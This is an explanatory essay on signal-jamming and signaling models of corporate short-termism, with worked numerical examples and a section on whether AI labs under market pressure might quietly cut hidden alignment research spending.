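# Hidden safety spending and corporate short-termism: do signal-jamming models apply to AI labs?

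## What is corporate myopia, and why might it affect AI safety work?

Corporate myopia, or short-termism, means giving up investments worth more than they cost in order to improve current results. Economists have mostly studied it in large companies with traded shares, but the same logic applies to a small shop.

Suppose a baker plans to sell the bakery in the spring. The ovens need a service that costs $5,000 and would save $12,000 in repairs next year. The baker skips it, which raises this year's profit by $5,000. If buyers pay six times annual profit for a bakery, the sale price rises by $30,000. The new owner then pays the $12,000 repair bill, so the two owners together are $7,000 worse off than if the baker had serviced the ovens.

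Buyers know that people who are about to sell skimp on maintenance, so they lower their offers to allow for it. But the lower offers don't get the ovens serviced. A baker who paid for the service and couldn't prove it would show a lower profit and still face the buyers' discount. So the baker skips the service, as the buyers expected.

The oven service is hidden spending, which means that outsiders such as the buyers cannot separate its amount from ordinary costs, here the shop's other repair and cleaning bills. A new shopfront would be visible spending, whose amount outsiders can see even if they cannot judge its quality. The bakery's annual profit is its headline metric, the figure investors watch to value a firm. For a bigger company, the headline metric may be earnings or revenue growth, and for an AI developer, perhaps a benchmark score, which is a model's result on a standard test.

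Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, describe myopia as a long-standing concern for US companies and trace it back at least to the economist Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). Stein treats a new factory as a visible investment. As an example of hidden investment, he describes a company that temporarily assigns extra staff to look after its clients, expecting loyalty in return, while its accounts show only higher operating expenses. A company may also invest by keeping prices low to win customers who will later find it inconvenient to switch, in which case a myopic company would charge too much.

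### Why investors treat current results as news

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, which investors can't observe, so they forecast them partly from this quarter's profit. Some of that profit reflects lasting strength and some of it luck. Because investors can't tell how much is due to each, they sensibly raise their forecast after a good quarter and lower it after a bad one.

*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, by Froot, Perold and Stein, uses two imaginary companies to show how a good investment can lower a company's share price. Each company is considering an extra $100 million of research that will eventually bring in $300 million. Company A's shareholders understand the project as well as its managers do, so the company's market value immediately rises by $200 million. Company B's shareholders see only that earnings have dropped by $100 million.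 They can't tell whether the money went into something valuable or the ongoing business is getting worse. Marking the shares down is reasonable given what they know, and doesn't require panic or impatience. Company B's managers must then choose between the firm's long-run value and its share price this year.

Accounting rules sharpen that choice for research. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains that companies in the United States charge research and development costs against profit as they incur them, with exceptions for some software and for certain assets bought for use in research. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, set this rule in 1974. Sinning, who studied how much the resulting figures help investors, reports that the board considered the link between research spending and later benefits so uncertain that recording the spending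 as an asset would not help anyone judge a company's earning power. International rules treat research the same way but let companies record some development costs as assets, according to fe.training's *Research and Development (R&D)*.

A $10 million factory with a ten-year life reduces reported profit by about $1 million a year, while $10 million of research reduces this year's profit by the full amount. A manager can therefore raise this year's profit about ten times as much by cancelling the research as by cancelling the factory, even if the two are equally valuable.

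Total research spending, however, is usually public. The IRS, the US tax authority, notes that companies report research and development as a separate line in their audited accounts when the amount is material. A firm therefore can't hide a halving of its research budget, but it can hide a shift of staff from slow projects to quick ones if the budget stays level. Stein concedes in a footnote that separate reporting helps, but adds that nobody can completely separate investment from running costs, so some long-term investment will always reduce any measure of current profit.

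### Where signal jamming comes from

Economists use the term "signal jamming" for secretly distorting a figure that others use to judge you, when they know you have reason to distort it and allow for that. In the bakery example, the buyers discount every seller's profit, and the baker skimps because of that discount.

The idea began as a theory of managers' careers. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999), written in 1982, examines the economist Eugene Fama's claim that managers don't need special contracts to work hard because they care about their reputations. In Holmstrom's model, nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Each year's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and they base next year's pay on the talent they infer from it. Extra effort can look like talent, so the manager works harder.

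Employers can work out how much effort a manager in that position will supply, and they subtract it from the manager's results to get an unbiased estimate of talent. But they subtract the expected effort whether or not the manager supplies it, so a manager who eases off looks less able than they are. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. The pressure is greatest early in a career, when employers have little other evidence of talent. If talent is fixed, the pressure falls to zero as the track record grows.

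Two features of this model carry over to companies. First, managers need no private knowledge of their own ability, only an action that others cannot observe. In ordinary signaling, by contrast, people who know they are good make a sacrifice to prove it. Second, the distortion need not do harm. Effort is useful, and the managers in Holmstrom's model would supply none without career worries. When talent keeps shifting over time, those worries can drive people to overwork early in their careers, but effort never settles above the efficient level. Whether signal jamming is wasteful depends on how people improve the figure. It is worse for a baker to do so by neglecting the ovens than for a manager to do so by staying late.

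The name came from a theory of price wars. In Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, a firm has just entered a market and does not know how profitable it will be there. It uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm attacks in order to interfere with that inference. *Predatory Pricing*, a study of strategic theory and legal policy, illustrates the tactic with coffee. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few cities of the eastern United States, where General Foods led with Maxwell House. General Foods cut its price in those cities below average variable cost, and at times below the cost of the raw beans. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its eastern expansion. (The Federal Trade Commission held the pricing lawful in 1984, finding that General Foods lacked market power.)

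Procter & Gamble knew about the coffee price cuts, which were made openly, but still could not tell how Folger would sell in normal conditions, so the jamming destroyed information. Stein's corporate version replaces the output in Holmstrom's model with company earnings, and effort with hidden cuts to investment. This distortion is secret, but investors who understand managers' motives can correct for it on average. They assume that managers have inflated earnings somewhat and discount them accordingly, so a company whose manager refuses to inflate earnings looks weaker even though it is healthier.

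### Three causes of myopia

Hidden action is only one reason a rational manager might favor the short term. Stein surveyed the theories of the 1980s and found that each rested on one of three imperfections: outsiders cannot see some of the managers' actions, managers start out knowing more about the firm's prospects than outsiders do, or share prices are wrong.

Signal-jamming models and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's work on managers' contracts both concern invisible actions. Laffont and Tirole pointed out that if owners cannot see investment, they will mistake its cost for the cost of slack management, so a manager who invests heavily will look lazy.

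Private information can reduce investment even when all spending is visible. If the managers of a sound company fear that a bidder will buy it cheaply, they may borrow heavily to buy back its shares. The buyback, which everyone can see, raises the share price but leaves less money for later investment. It also tells investors something about which firms are strong, because weaker firms find the extra debt harder to bear. In Stein's signal-jamming model, investors learn nothing from inflated earnings that they would not have learned from honest ones, so Stein considered signal jamming in one sense the more pessimistic theory.

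What investors can observe also affects whether short-termism leads to too little investment or too much. Bebchuk and Stole (1994), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment*, found that managers with short horizons invest too little when investors cannot observe the amount invested, and too much when investors can observe the amount but not its productivity.

Inefficient share prices can cause short-termism even when shareholders know as much as managers do. If some traders buy and sell on mood, prices can differ from a company's true value for some time. Managers who must sell their shares soon cannot count on a fair price, so long projects seem riskier to them and they demand a higher return before approving one. This is probably the version of short-termism most familiar from newspapers, in which frequent trading harms companies that invest for the long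 term. Froot and colleagues looked for evidence of it in data running to 1990 and found little. Turnover on the New York Stock Exchange had risen from 12% of shares a year in 1960 to 73% in 1987, yet the month-to-month volatility of share prices showed no clear long-run trend, and countries with busier stock markets did not have more volatile ones. This is evidence against one way that fast trading could lead to low investment, though it does not establish that prices were right. It led the three economists to put more weight on the gap between what managers know and what shareholders know.

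### Alignment research as a candidate for cuts

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of a lab's safety spending, which is all the money, staff and computing power the lab devotes to preventing harm. Safety spending also covers work such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the lab's models from theft. Computing power, or compute, is a main input of AI research and an expensive one, usually measured in chip-hours. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

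Froot and colleagues list three conditions for share prices to cause underinvestment. Managers must care about the current price, shareholders must be less able than managers to tell useful spending from waste, and the price must respond to a current measure that the spending makes worse. There is at least some sign of each at Anthropic.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, 2026), which puts them in the baker's position for that tenth. As a legal counterweight, Anthropic's amended prospectus, *S-1/A-3* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people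 its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It is hard for outsiders to know how far this duty extends to a research budget.

As for shareholders' knowledge, a single line for research and development does not reveal how much of it went to alignment.

Anthropic's estimated value responded to current results even before its shares were listed. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called this "not good growth" and estimated from prediction markets that the company's expected value fell by about 4% on the news. He thought the drop would have been bigger if people had not already known that Anthropic's models had gone through a difficult period.

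Revenue growth was the figure that disappointed people there. Expensing research does not reduce revenue, so if revenue is the headline metric, it matters less than it would at a company that investors value on its profits. Alignment work can still hold revenue back by occupying chips and researchers that could have been improving the next product or serving customers. The lost sales are a real cost, but they do not appear in the lab's accounts.

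A manager who needs a better quarter, and wants nobody outside to notice how it came about, might cut alignment research first. If a lab underfunds its product teams, its sales will suffer, and if it cancels a data center, it will have to explain the decision to investors. Alignment research has no revenue of its own, and investors would struggle to verify its results. Much of its benefit, if it works, consists of accidents that never happen.

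A lab under pressure to raise current income may cut alignment research first, but not merely because investors can't see it. Much of what a lab does is hidden from investors, including long-range research unrelated to safety and routine software maintenance. In Stein's model, managers who are raising current income first give up the hidden projects with the lowest return to the firm, then move on to better ones as the pressure grows. Alignment research would go first only if it were harder to see than the other candidates or worth less to the lab. It could well be worth less because of externalities, the effects of a firm's choices on people outside it. If most of the people a safer model protects are neither customers nor shareholders, the lab captures only a small part of the research's value, and even patient owners who don't plan to sell might drop it. However, customers pay for models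 that do what they ask, and some alignment research produces such models.

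## How can managers cut good investments if investors are not fooled?

In Stein's 1989 model, share prices are right on average, yet managers can still turn down projects that return 40% a year when shareholders would be content with 10%. Many economists in the 1980s thought this couldn't happen, at least in companies with traded shares, and the model shows where their reasoning fails. They argued that if nobody can systematically fool the market, a manager who gives up a good investment to improve this year's profit will only push the share price down, so a manager who cares about the price won't do it.

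### Borrowing from next year

The model starts from a company's natural earnings, meaning what it would earn in a year if its manager didn't tamper with the figure. They have two parts:

natural earnings in year t = zₜ + vₜ

The permanent part, z, equals last year's value plus a random shock, so a gain or loss tends to last. The transitory part, v, is noise, such as a one-off order or a strike, that doesn't affect the next year. Nobody, including the manager, observes z and v separately.

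The manager can, however, add to this year's earnings by secretly borrowing an amount b from next year's. The company repays c(b) a year later, so reported earnings are

eₜ = zₜ + vₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

Stein uses "borrowing" to mean skipping a worthwhile investment or selling an asset before it matures. In this sense, the baker who skipped the oven service borrowed $5,000, with $12,000 to repay later.

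The slope of the repayment function c at zero, c'(0), is 1 + r, where r is the return that shareholders require. If r is 10%, the first dollar borrowed costs $1.10 next year, which is a fair price. The manager cuts the least valuable projects first, so c is convex and each further dollar costs more than the one before. Any borrowing above zero therefore destroys value, and an owner who never meant to sell would want none.

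### How investors read the earnings

Investors can't see b, the amount borrowed, so they assume it is the same every year. They subtract it from reported earnings and add back the repayment on the previous year's loan to estimate natural earnings, which they use to forecast future earnings.

The news weight, α₀, is how much the forecast of future earnings should rise when current earnings rise by one unit. It depends on k, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the noise.

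The formula for α₀ takes only a few steps. Measure all uncertainty in units of the noise variance, and let p be investors' uncertainty about the permanent part just before the company reports. The best weight to put on the new figure is p/(p + 1), which also happens to be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The next permanent shock then adds k. Once this process has settled down, p is the same every year, so p = α₀ + k. Putting that into α₀ = p/(p + 1) gives α₀² + kα₀ − k = 0, and the positive solution is

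α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

Stein took this result from the 1982 version of Holmstrom's paper. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the version published in 1999 and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.)

When noise is much larger than permanent shocks, k is near zero, and so is α₀ because investors do better to rely on the long-run record. When permanent shocks dominate, α₀ approaches 1 and past earnings hardly matter. If the two variances are equal, k = 1 and α₀ = 0.618. Investors then give this year's earnings a weight of about 62%, last year's 24%, the year before's 9%, and all earlier years the rest.

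The share price P is the discounted sum of the earnings that investors expect after this year. It excludes this year's earnings because the company has already paid them out as a dividend. Since changes in the permanent part of earnings last, investors raise their forecast for every later year by α₀ when they see one extra unit of earnings. The price therefore rises by α₀/r. With α₀ at 0.618 and r at 10%, an extra $1 million of earnings adds $6.18 million to the company's market value, close to the multiple of six in the bakery example.

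### The manager's choice

The manager enters each year owning shares, collects the dividend, sells a fraction π of the shares at the market price and keeps the rest. This fraction is the price weight. The manager chooses b to make the following as large as possible:

eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

The formula treats the manager as owner of the whole company, but a smaller stake would shrink every term in proportion, so the manager would make the same choice. It leaves out earnings after next year because this year's borrowing doesn't affect them.

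Consider one more dollar of borrowing. It adds $1 to the dividend. It raises the share price by α₀/r, and the manager gains πα₀/r on the shares sold. Next year it costs the company c'(b), of which the manager bears only the fraction 1 − π, discounted by a year. The manager stops borrowing when gains and costs balance:

1 + πα₀/r − (1 − π)c'(b)/(1 + r) = 0

Rearranging gives the model's main result:

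c'(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα₀/r]

The left-hand side, minus one, is the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which the manager will approve a hidden investment. It would equal r for a manager who cared only about long-run value. It is higher here for two reasons, one in each bracket. The first bracket divides by 1 − π because the manager sells some shares before the repayment falls due, to buyers who can't see how big the repayment is. The second adds the gain from selling those shares at a price that good earnings have raised.

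Suppose that r is 10%, the manager sells 5% of the shares each year, and k = 1. Then

c'(b) = (1.10/0.95) × (1 + 0.05 × 0.618/0.10) = 1.158 × 1.309 = 1.52

The hurdle rate is 52% instead of 10%, even though the manager is selling only 5% of the company. For example, a hidden project might cost $1 million now and return $1.4 million next year. That return is worth $1.27 million today, so a patient owner would approve the project. The manager would give up $1 million of dividend. Because earnings would be $1 million lower, the company's market value would also fall by $6.18 million, reducing the manager's proceeds from the sale by $309,000. The manager would lose $1.309 million in total, but their remaining 95% of the return is worth only $1.21 million today, so they would reject the project.

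The hurdle rate doesn't depend on the exact shape of c, but the amount of borrowing does. If c(b) = 1.1b + 0.05b², with amounts in millions of dollars, the manager borrows $4.16 million and the company repays $5.44 million a year later. That repayment has a present value of $4.94 million, so each round of borrowing destroys about $0.79 million of value.

The borrowing raises reported earnings only in the first year. From the second year on, the manager borrows another $4.16 million each year but repays $5.44 million on the previous loan, so reported earnings are $1.28 million below the natural earnings an honest manager would report.

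The table varies the example, keeping r at 10% and the same repayment function.

| Case | π | α₀ | Hurdle rate | Borrowing ($ million) | Value destroyed per round ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (k = 1) | 0.05 | 0.618 | 52% | 4.16 | 0.79 |
| Manager ignores today's price | 0 | 0.618 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Noisier earnings (k = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.270 | 31% | 2.14 | 0.21 |
| Earnings carry no news (k = 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 16% | 0.58 | 0.02 |
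| Manager sells twice as much (k = 1) | 0.10 | 0.618 | 98% | 8.78 | 3.50 |

Doubling π from 5% to 10% more than quadruples the loss, because the manager borrows about twice as much and takes the extra money from better projects.

More patient investors would not help either. If shareholders required a return of only 5%, the hurdle rate in the worked example would be 79%, higher than before. Patient investors will pay more for an improvement that looks permanent, so the manager has more to gain by faking one.

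### Why honesty does not last

If investors trusted the manager completely and subtracted nothing from reported earnings, the manager in the worked example could borrow $4.16 million and raise the company's market value by $25.7 million. The manager would have a reason to do this, because they would be $0.75 million better off than by staying honest, even after their share of the repayment.

Now suppose investors expect borrowing of $4.16 million. An honest manager would fall short of what they expect and again end up $0.75 million worse off. The loss is the same because the investors' guess shifts the share price by a fixed amount, whatever the manager does. The manager's best choice is therefore $4.16 million in either case, so that is the only guess that turns out to be right.

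Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain if they could trust each other. If the two sides cooperated, managers would not borrow and investors would not apply a discount. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, because the manager would want to start borrowing.

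The comparison is imperfect because investors who buy the shares pay a fair price and lose nothing on average. The loss falls on whoever owned the company when the market came to expect borrowing, including the manager, who would prove their honesty if they could.

Bebchuk and Levit (2019), in *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?*, found the same result in a two-period version of the model. Their manager need not sell any shares but wants to keep the job, and shareholders may replace a manager whose first-period profits are poor. Shareholders again correctly guess how much the manager has inflated profits, and the manager inflates them anyway.

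Before any of this happens, the shareholders vote on how hard it should be to remove a manager. Those who plan to sell early want exactly the same rules as the long-term holders, because buyers can see the rules and will pay less for the shares if the rules encourage myopia. Short-termism in this model depends on the manager's action being hidden, and having short-term owners is not enough to produce it. Bebchuk and Levit also found that long-term shareholders might accept some myopia in exchange for being able to remove a bad manager.

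### Jensen's objection and Stein's reply

In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Michael Jensen, the most prominent economist on the other side, separated the claim that managers are shortsighted from the claim that markets are. He thought the evidence contradicted the claim about markets, because investors pay far more per dollar of current earnings for some companies than for others, which they wouldn't do if they valued only current earnings. He believed that some managers were shortsighted, either because they owned little stock and their pay rewarded accounting profit, or because they misunderstood what moves share prices. The natural remedy would be to give managers more reason to care about the share price.

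In Stein's model, the problem gets worse the more managers care about today's stock price. The two positions are closer than they sound, though. Stock that managers can sell now, or expect to lose in a takeover, encourages them to borrow from future earnings, but stock they have to keep for years discourages it, because they will still own it when those earnings fall.

Jarrell, Lehn and Marr (1985), three economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, put the objection more bluntly in *Institutional Ownership, Tender Offers, and Long-Term Investments*. They concluded that it is "futile" for managers to try to fend off a takeover by raising earnings at the expense of good projects. They studied 62 companies that announced research projects between 1973 and 1983, and found that the companies' shares beat the market by an average of 0.80% over two days. They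 considered cuts to such projects "too visible" for sophisticated investors to miss, but accepted that managers might sometimes inflate earnings in ways that are costly to detect.

Stein showed that the short-termism argument works even if investors are not persistently fooled. Jarrell and colleagues had thought it required them to be. How much investors can see is still in dispute. Companies had chosen to announce the 62 projects, so we can learn little from them about research that managers drop quietly.

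Jensen also relied on a larger study, McConnell and Muscarella's *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985), which examined 658 announcements of company-wide investment budgets from 1975 to 1981. When industrial companies announced an increase, their shares returned 1.21% on average over two days, compared with 0.19% over two ordinary days. When they announced a decrease, their shares fell by 1.52%. Public utilities' shares did not react detectably in either direction. McConnell and Muscarella had predicted this, reasoning that regulators set utilities' prices so that new investment earns only the return investors require, and so adds nothing to share value.

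Jensen concluded that the market isn't myopic. Stein accepted this but disputed the further inference that managers have no reason to underinvest. Suppose everyone knows that a company approves only projects that return at least 52%. When it announces a new project costing $100 million, investors can infer that the project will bring in at least $152 million next year, which is worth $138 million today. The company's value should rise by at least $38 million. If the company required a return of only 10%, a project that just met that requirement would add nothing. So the more good projects managers turn down, the more the company's value should rise when they announce one.

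We would therefore expect share prices to rise on investment news whether or not companies invest enough. The study is evidence against the idea that investors dislike all long-term spending, but we can't infer the hurdle rate from it. It also mostly covers visible spending, since only eight of the 547 announcements by industrial companies were for research and development alone.

Jensen had a different reason for welcoming pressure from the stock market, which Stein's reply does not refute. Managers like to expand because a bigger company brings them more power and often more pay, so they may spend spare cash on projects that aren't worth their cost. On this view, complaints about market pressure are self-serving. Stein discusses Steven Kaplan's study, which found that companies cut both running costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed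 money. Jensen's followers could interpret these cuts as a reduction in waste, but Stein suspected that companies had also cut some good projects, including some recorded as running costs.

Stein assumes that every project the manager gives up was worth keeping, so in his model pressure can only do harm. In a real company with both good and bad hidden projects, pressure would presumably lead managers to cut some of each, and we can't tell from the theory which they would cut more of.

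### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that outsiders can't observe b. If they could, they would subtract the true loan from this year's earnings and the true repayment from next year's forecast. The repayment would then lower the price of the shares the manager was selling, as well as the value of those the manager kept. The manager would bear all of it, and the condition would become c'(b) = 1 + r, for any value of π. (This supposes that investors also know what the skipped investment was worth. Seeing the amount without knowing the quality is a different problem.)

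The price weight, π, must also be above zero. Besides share sales, π can represent pay tied to the current share price, the need to raise money by issuing new shares, or the chance that a hostile bidder takes over the company and forces the manager to sell. A company with plenty of cash has a lower π because it can go without new investors for longer. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies, reported in 1985, in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last.

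According to Froot and colleagues, roughly 10% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, were taken over during the 1980s in deals that began as hostile bids. That is about 1% a year, which suggests a π of about 0.01. With everything else as in the worked example, the hurdle rate would then be 18%. This is a much smaller distortion than 52%, though still a costly one, and some companies were surely in more danger than the average. Takeovers alone would not have produced a hurdle rate near 52%, so a strong effect requires managers to have other reasons to care about today's price.

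Third, current results must be informative about future ones. They are less so at a start-up whose product doesn't exist yet, which is why Stein doubted that research units should be merged with mature firms. When α₀ is zero, most of the distortion and nearly all of the loss disappear, but the table shows that the hurdle rate is still 16%, because the manager still sells some shares before the repayment is due.

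Finally, the manager has to sell shares before the skipped investment reduces profits, which in the model always happens the next year. If profits fell in the same year, reported earnings would already include the loss, and the manager would gain nothing by skipping the investment. A longer delay should make the problem worse, since the manager could sell more shares in the meantime, but Stein did not work out that case.

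Stein also acknowledges "a slight time consistency problem" in the manager's objective. Each year the manager plans to sell the fraction π once and hold the rest of their shares forever, but the next year they sell again. He says a succession of managers could replace the single manager, and that the main results don't depend on this simplification. The two-period version supports this claim, since the manager makes the choice only once.

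### Why accounts may not reveal the cuts

Stein warned that if managers behave this way, it would be difficult to detect from company accounts. The investments that accounts record most accurately, such as factories and equipment, are the ones managers are least likely to sacrifice to raise the share price. A researcher who finds that companies under pressure build as many factories as others has therefore tested the theory where it predicts the smallest effect.

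Reported earnings don't reveal the borrowing either. In the worked example, once borrowing has become routine, it lowers reported earnings by $1.28 million every year. An honest company whose business was $1.28 million a year less profitable would report exactly the same figures, so no statistical test on those earnings could tell the two companies apart.

Froot and colleagues faced the same obstacle, so they examined the conditions for underinvestment rather than measuring it directly. They expected that later work would need detailed studies of particular kinds of investment. A theory about spending that accounts do not show is also hard to refute with accounts. The theory does make indirect predictions. Hidden cuts should be deeper where managers have more to gain from today's share price, and where investors treat current earnings as a better guide to the future.

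## What happens when investors can see the spending but not its quality?

The underinvestment in Stein's model would disappear if investors could see the spending and also judge each project. Usually they can see only the spending. Even if a company publishes its exact research budget, shareholders still won't know whether the research is any good.

In *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, the journal version of their working paper, Bebchuk and Stole (1993) found that firms underinvest when investors can't see how much they invest, and overinvest when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. Both are relative to what the firm would invest if investors knew everything its managers know.

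### Two firms and a visible budget

An example with two firms shows how visible spending becomes excessive. Each firm can invest I million dollars in a project that later returns 2θ√I million, where θ measures how productive the firm's investment is. The weak firm has a θ of 1 and the strong firm has a θ of 1.5. Because of the square root, each extra dollar returns less than the one before. Ignoring interest, the project is worth 2θ√I − I million after costs.

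If everyone knew θ, each firm would invest until the last dollar returned one dollar, which happens when I = θ². The weak firm would invest $1 million and the strong firm $2.25 million, and each would be worth the amount it invested.

Now suppose investors see I, but only the managers know θ. The managers give equal weight to today's share price and the firm's true value, as they would if about to sell half their shares. If investors took a $2.25 million budget as proof that a firm is strong, the weak firm would spend that much too. Its true value would drop to $0.75 million, but investors would price it at $2.25 million. Its manager would get the average of the two, $1.5 million, compared with only $1 million for being honest.

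The strong firm therefore has to invest an amount that the weak firm wouldn't want to copy. A weak firm that passes for strong has a price of 3√I − I and a true value of 2√I − I, which average 2.5√I − I. Copying stops paying when this average falls to 1:

2.5√I − I = 1, so √I = 2 and I = 4

(The equation has another solution, I = 0.25, but the strong firm would then be worth only $1.25 million.) At $4 million, the strong firm is worth 3 × 2 − 4 = $2 million. It has invested $1.75 million too much and lost $0.25 million of value to show investors that it is strong. Its manager still prefers this to looking weak, which would bring an average of at most $1.56 million.

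Strong firms won't settle at a budget of $2.25 million and accept being copied, because each could gain by spending more. Suppose 80% of firms are strong. If every firm invested $2.25 million, investors would price each one at $1.95 million, and a strong firm's manager would average $2.1 million instead of $2 million. But a strong firm could do better still by raising its budget to $3 million. Weak firms wouldn't follow at first, because they do slightly better by staying at $2.25 million. Once the strong firms had left, though, investors would know that the remaining firms were weak and mark them down, so the weak firms would move to $3 million too. The increases end at $4 million, with both kinds of manager worse off than they were at $2.25 million.

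How much the strong firm wastes depends on the weight managers give today's price. If the weight is one-sixth or less, the weak firm won't copy even a budget of $2.25 million, and neither firm distorts its investment. As the weight approaches 1, the strong firm has to invest almost $6.85 million, and its value falls to about $1 million, no more than the weak firm's. The safe range below one-sixth exists only because the two firms are so different. With many firms of slightly different quality, each would have a close rival ready to copy it, and even a small weight on today's price would cause some overinvestment.

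The same strong firm invests too little if investors know θ but can't see I. They then price the shares on the investment they expect, so the actual amount doesn't affect the price. The manager bears the whole cost through a lower dividend but sells half the shares, and so keeps only half the return. The manager therefore stops investing when the last dollar returns $2, at about $0.56 million. The firm is then worth $1.69 million. If investors also treated low earnings as bad news, as they do in Stein's model, the manager would invest even less.

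Investors who can see the budget welcome a large one because they take it as a sign that the firm is strong. McConnell and Muscarella found that share prices rose when companies announced bigger investment budgets. Those gains are therefore consistent with overinvestment as well as with the underinvestment Stein described.

### When the figures are only roughly right

Most companies fall between these cases. Their managers know more than investors about the quality of projects, and the published figures measure investment imperfectly. Kanodia, Singh and Spero (2005) found in *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement* that some imprecision could make a firm more valuable.

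*How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?* (Liang, 2019) uses a version of their model in which the current owner collects this year's profit and then sells the whole firm. A project's later revenue is γ times its immediate revenue, θ again measures profitability, and c determines how fast costs rise. The best investment is (1 + γ)θ/c. If published figures are useless, the firm invests only θ/c, because the later revenue goes to the next owner and the price doesn't respond to what the firm spent. If the figures are perfect but investors don't know θ, the firm invests (1 + 2γ)θ/c to look profitable.

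Those two amounts are equally far from the best one, and in this model they destroy equal value. Replacing useless figures with perfect ones would turn underinvestment into overinvestment and gain nothing. With figures of middling quality, the firm invests

(1 + 2γβ²)θ/c

where β is the share of the variance in reported investment that reflects real differences between firms. The two errors cancel when 2β² = 1, or β is about 71%. Firms invest too much if the figures are more accurate than that and too little if they are less accurate.

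Liang fitted the model to US listed companies from 1986 to 2015 and concluded that they overinvest in research, buildings and equipment. The estimates imply that companies raise research spending by 0.98 for each unit of profitability, when the best response would be about 0.55. That gap is hard to believe, and may be largely due to the assumption that the owner always sells out before the later revenue arrives. Liang also had to leave out the 42% of observations in which a company reported no research figure, though some of those companies held patents. The estimate therefore applies only to research that investors could see, and doesn't rule out deep cuts to research they couldn't see.

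### Signaling and signal jamming

The strong firm's extra $1.75 million is a signal in the economist's sense. Its manager knows θ in advance, investing heavily costs a strong firm less than a weak one, and investors can tell the two firms apart by their budgets. The borrowing in Stein's model also wastes money, but investors learn nothing from it because every manager has the same reason to borrow.

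Signaling can lead companies to invest too much, but it can also lead them to cut investment, as signal jamming can. Aghamolla and colleagues model companies whose share prices have fallen, where only the managers know whether the cause is temporary. A sound company can show that it is healthy by cutting research to reach its earnings forecast, because a company in lasting trouble would find this too expensive to imitate.

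They tested the idea on a scandal that began in September 2003, when US regulators investigated several mutual fund families for illegal trading. Savers withdrew their money and the funds sold shares, which put pressure on companies' share prices for reasons unrelated to the companies' performance. When the tainted funds' stake in a company was one standard deviation larger, the company was 16.4 percentage points more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research. The average likelihood across the sample was 11.2%. Heavily exposed companies that beat forecasts by more than three cents a share did not show this pattern, perhaps because they did not need to reassure investors.

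Investors responded better to earnings reached through research cuts, but only at the more exposed companies. Over the next three years, those companies' shares also outperformed the shares of similar companies that were more likely to be in real trouble. Shares pushed down by forced selling would probably have recovered anyway, so the later returns are better evidence that the companies were sound than that the cuts helped them. In the model, managers still cut research below the level they would choose if they had no need to signal.

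Managers can also make poor choices without signaling or jamming anything. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, consider a risk-averse manager whose future pay depends on how able the manager seems. If employers can see how risky each project is, the manager will choose the riskiest one, whatever its expected return, because an outcome that is mostly luck will hardly change their opinion. If employers can't see the risk, and the projects have equal expected returns, the manager will choose the safest, because employers will mistake bad luck for a lack of talent. Here too, the distortion changes direction when outsiders can see the choice.

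### Work that nobody measures

So far each firm has had only one thing to invest in. But a company that overspends on work that investors can see will probably take the money and staff from work they can't see.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem inside a firm, where an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. It begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill them for the test.

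Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a contractor remodeling a house. Suppose the contractor will work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The homeowner asks for 25 hours of careful work and 15 hours of keeping the job on schedule, and the contractor agrees. If the homeowner then adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent keeping to schedule earn extra money, so the contractor stops taking care altogether. If a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, any bonus is worse than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward punctuality, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

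The bonus does so much damage because the contractor can move hours freely between the tasks. If doing one task made the other easier, rewarding the measured task would encourage both. Employers can also give the measurable work to one person and the rest to another.

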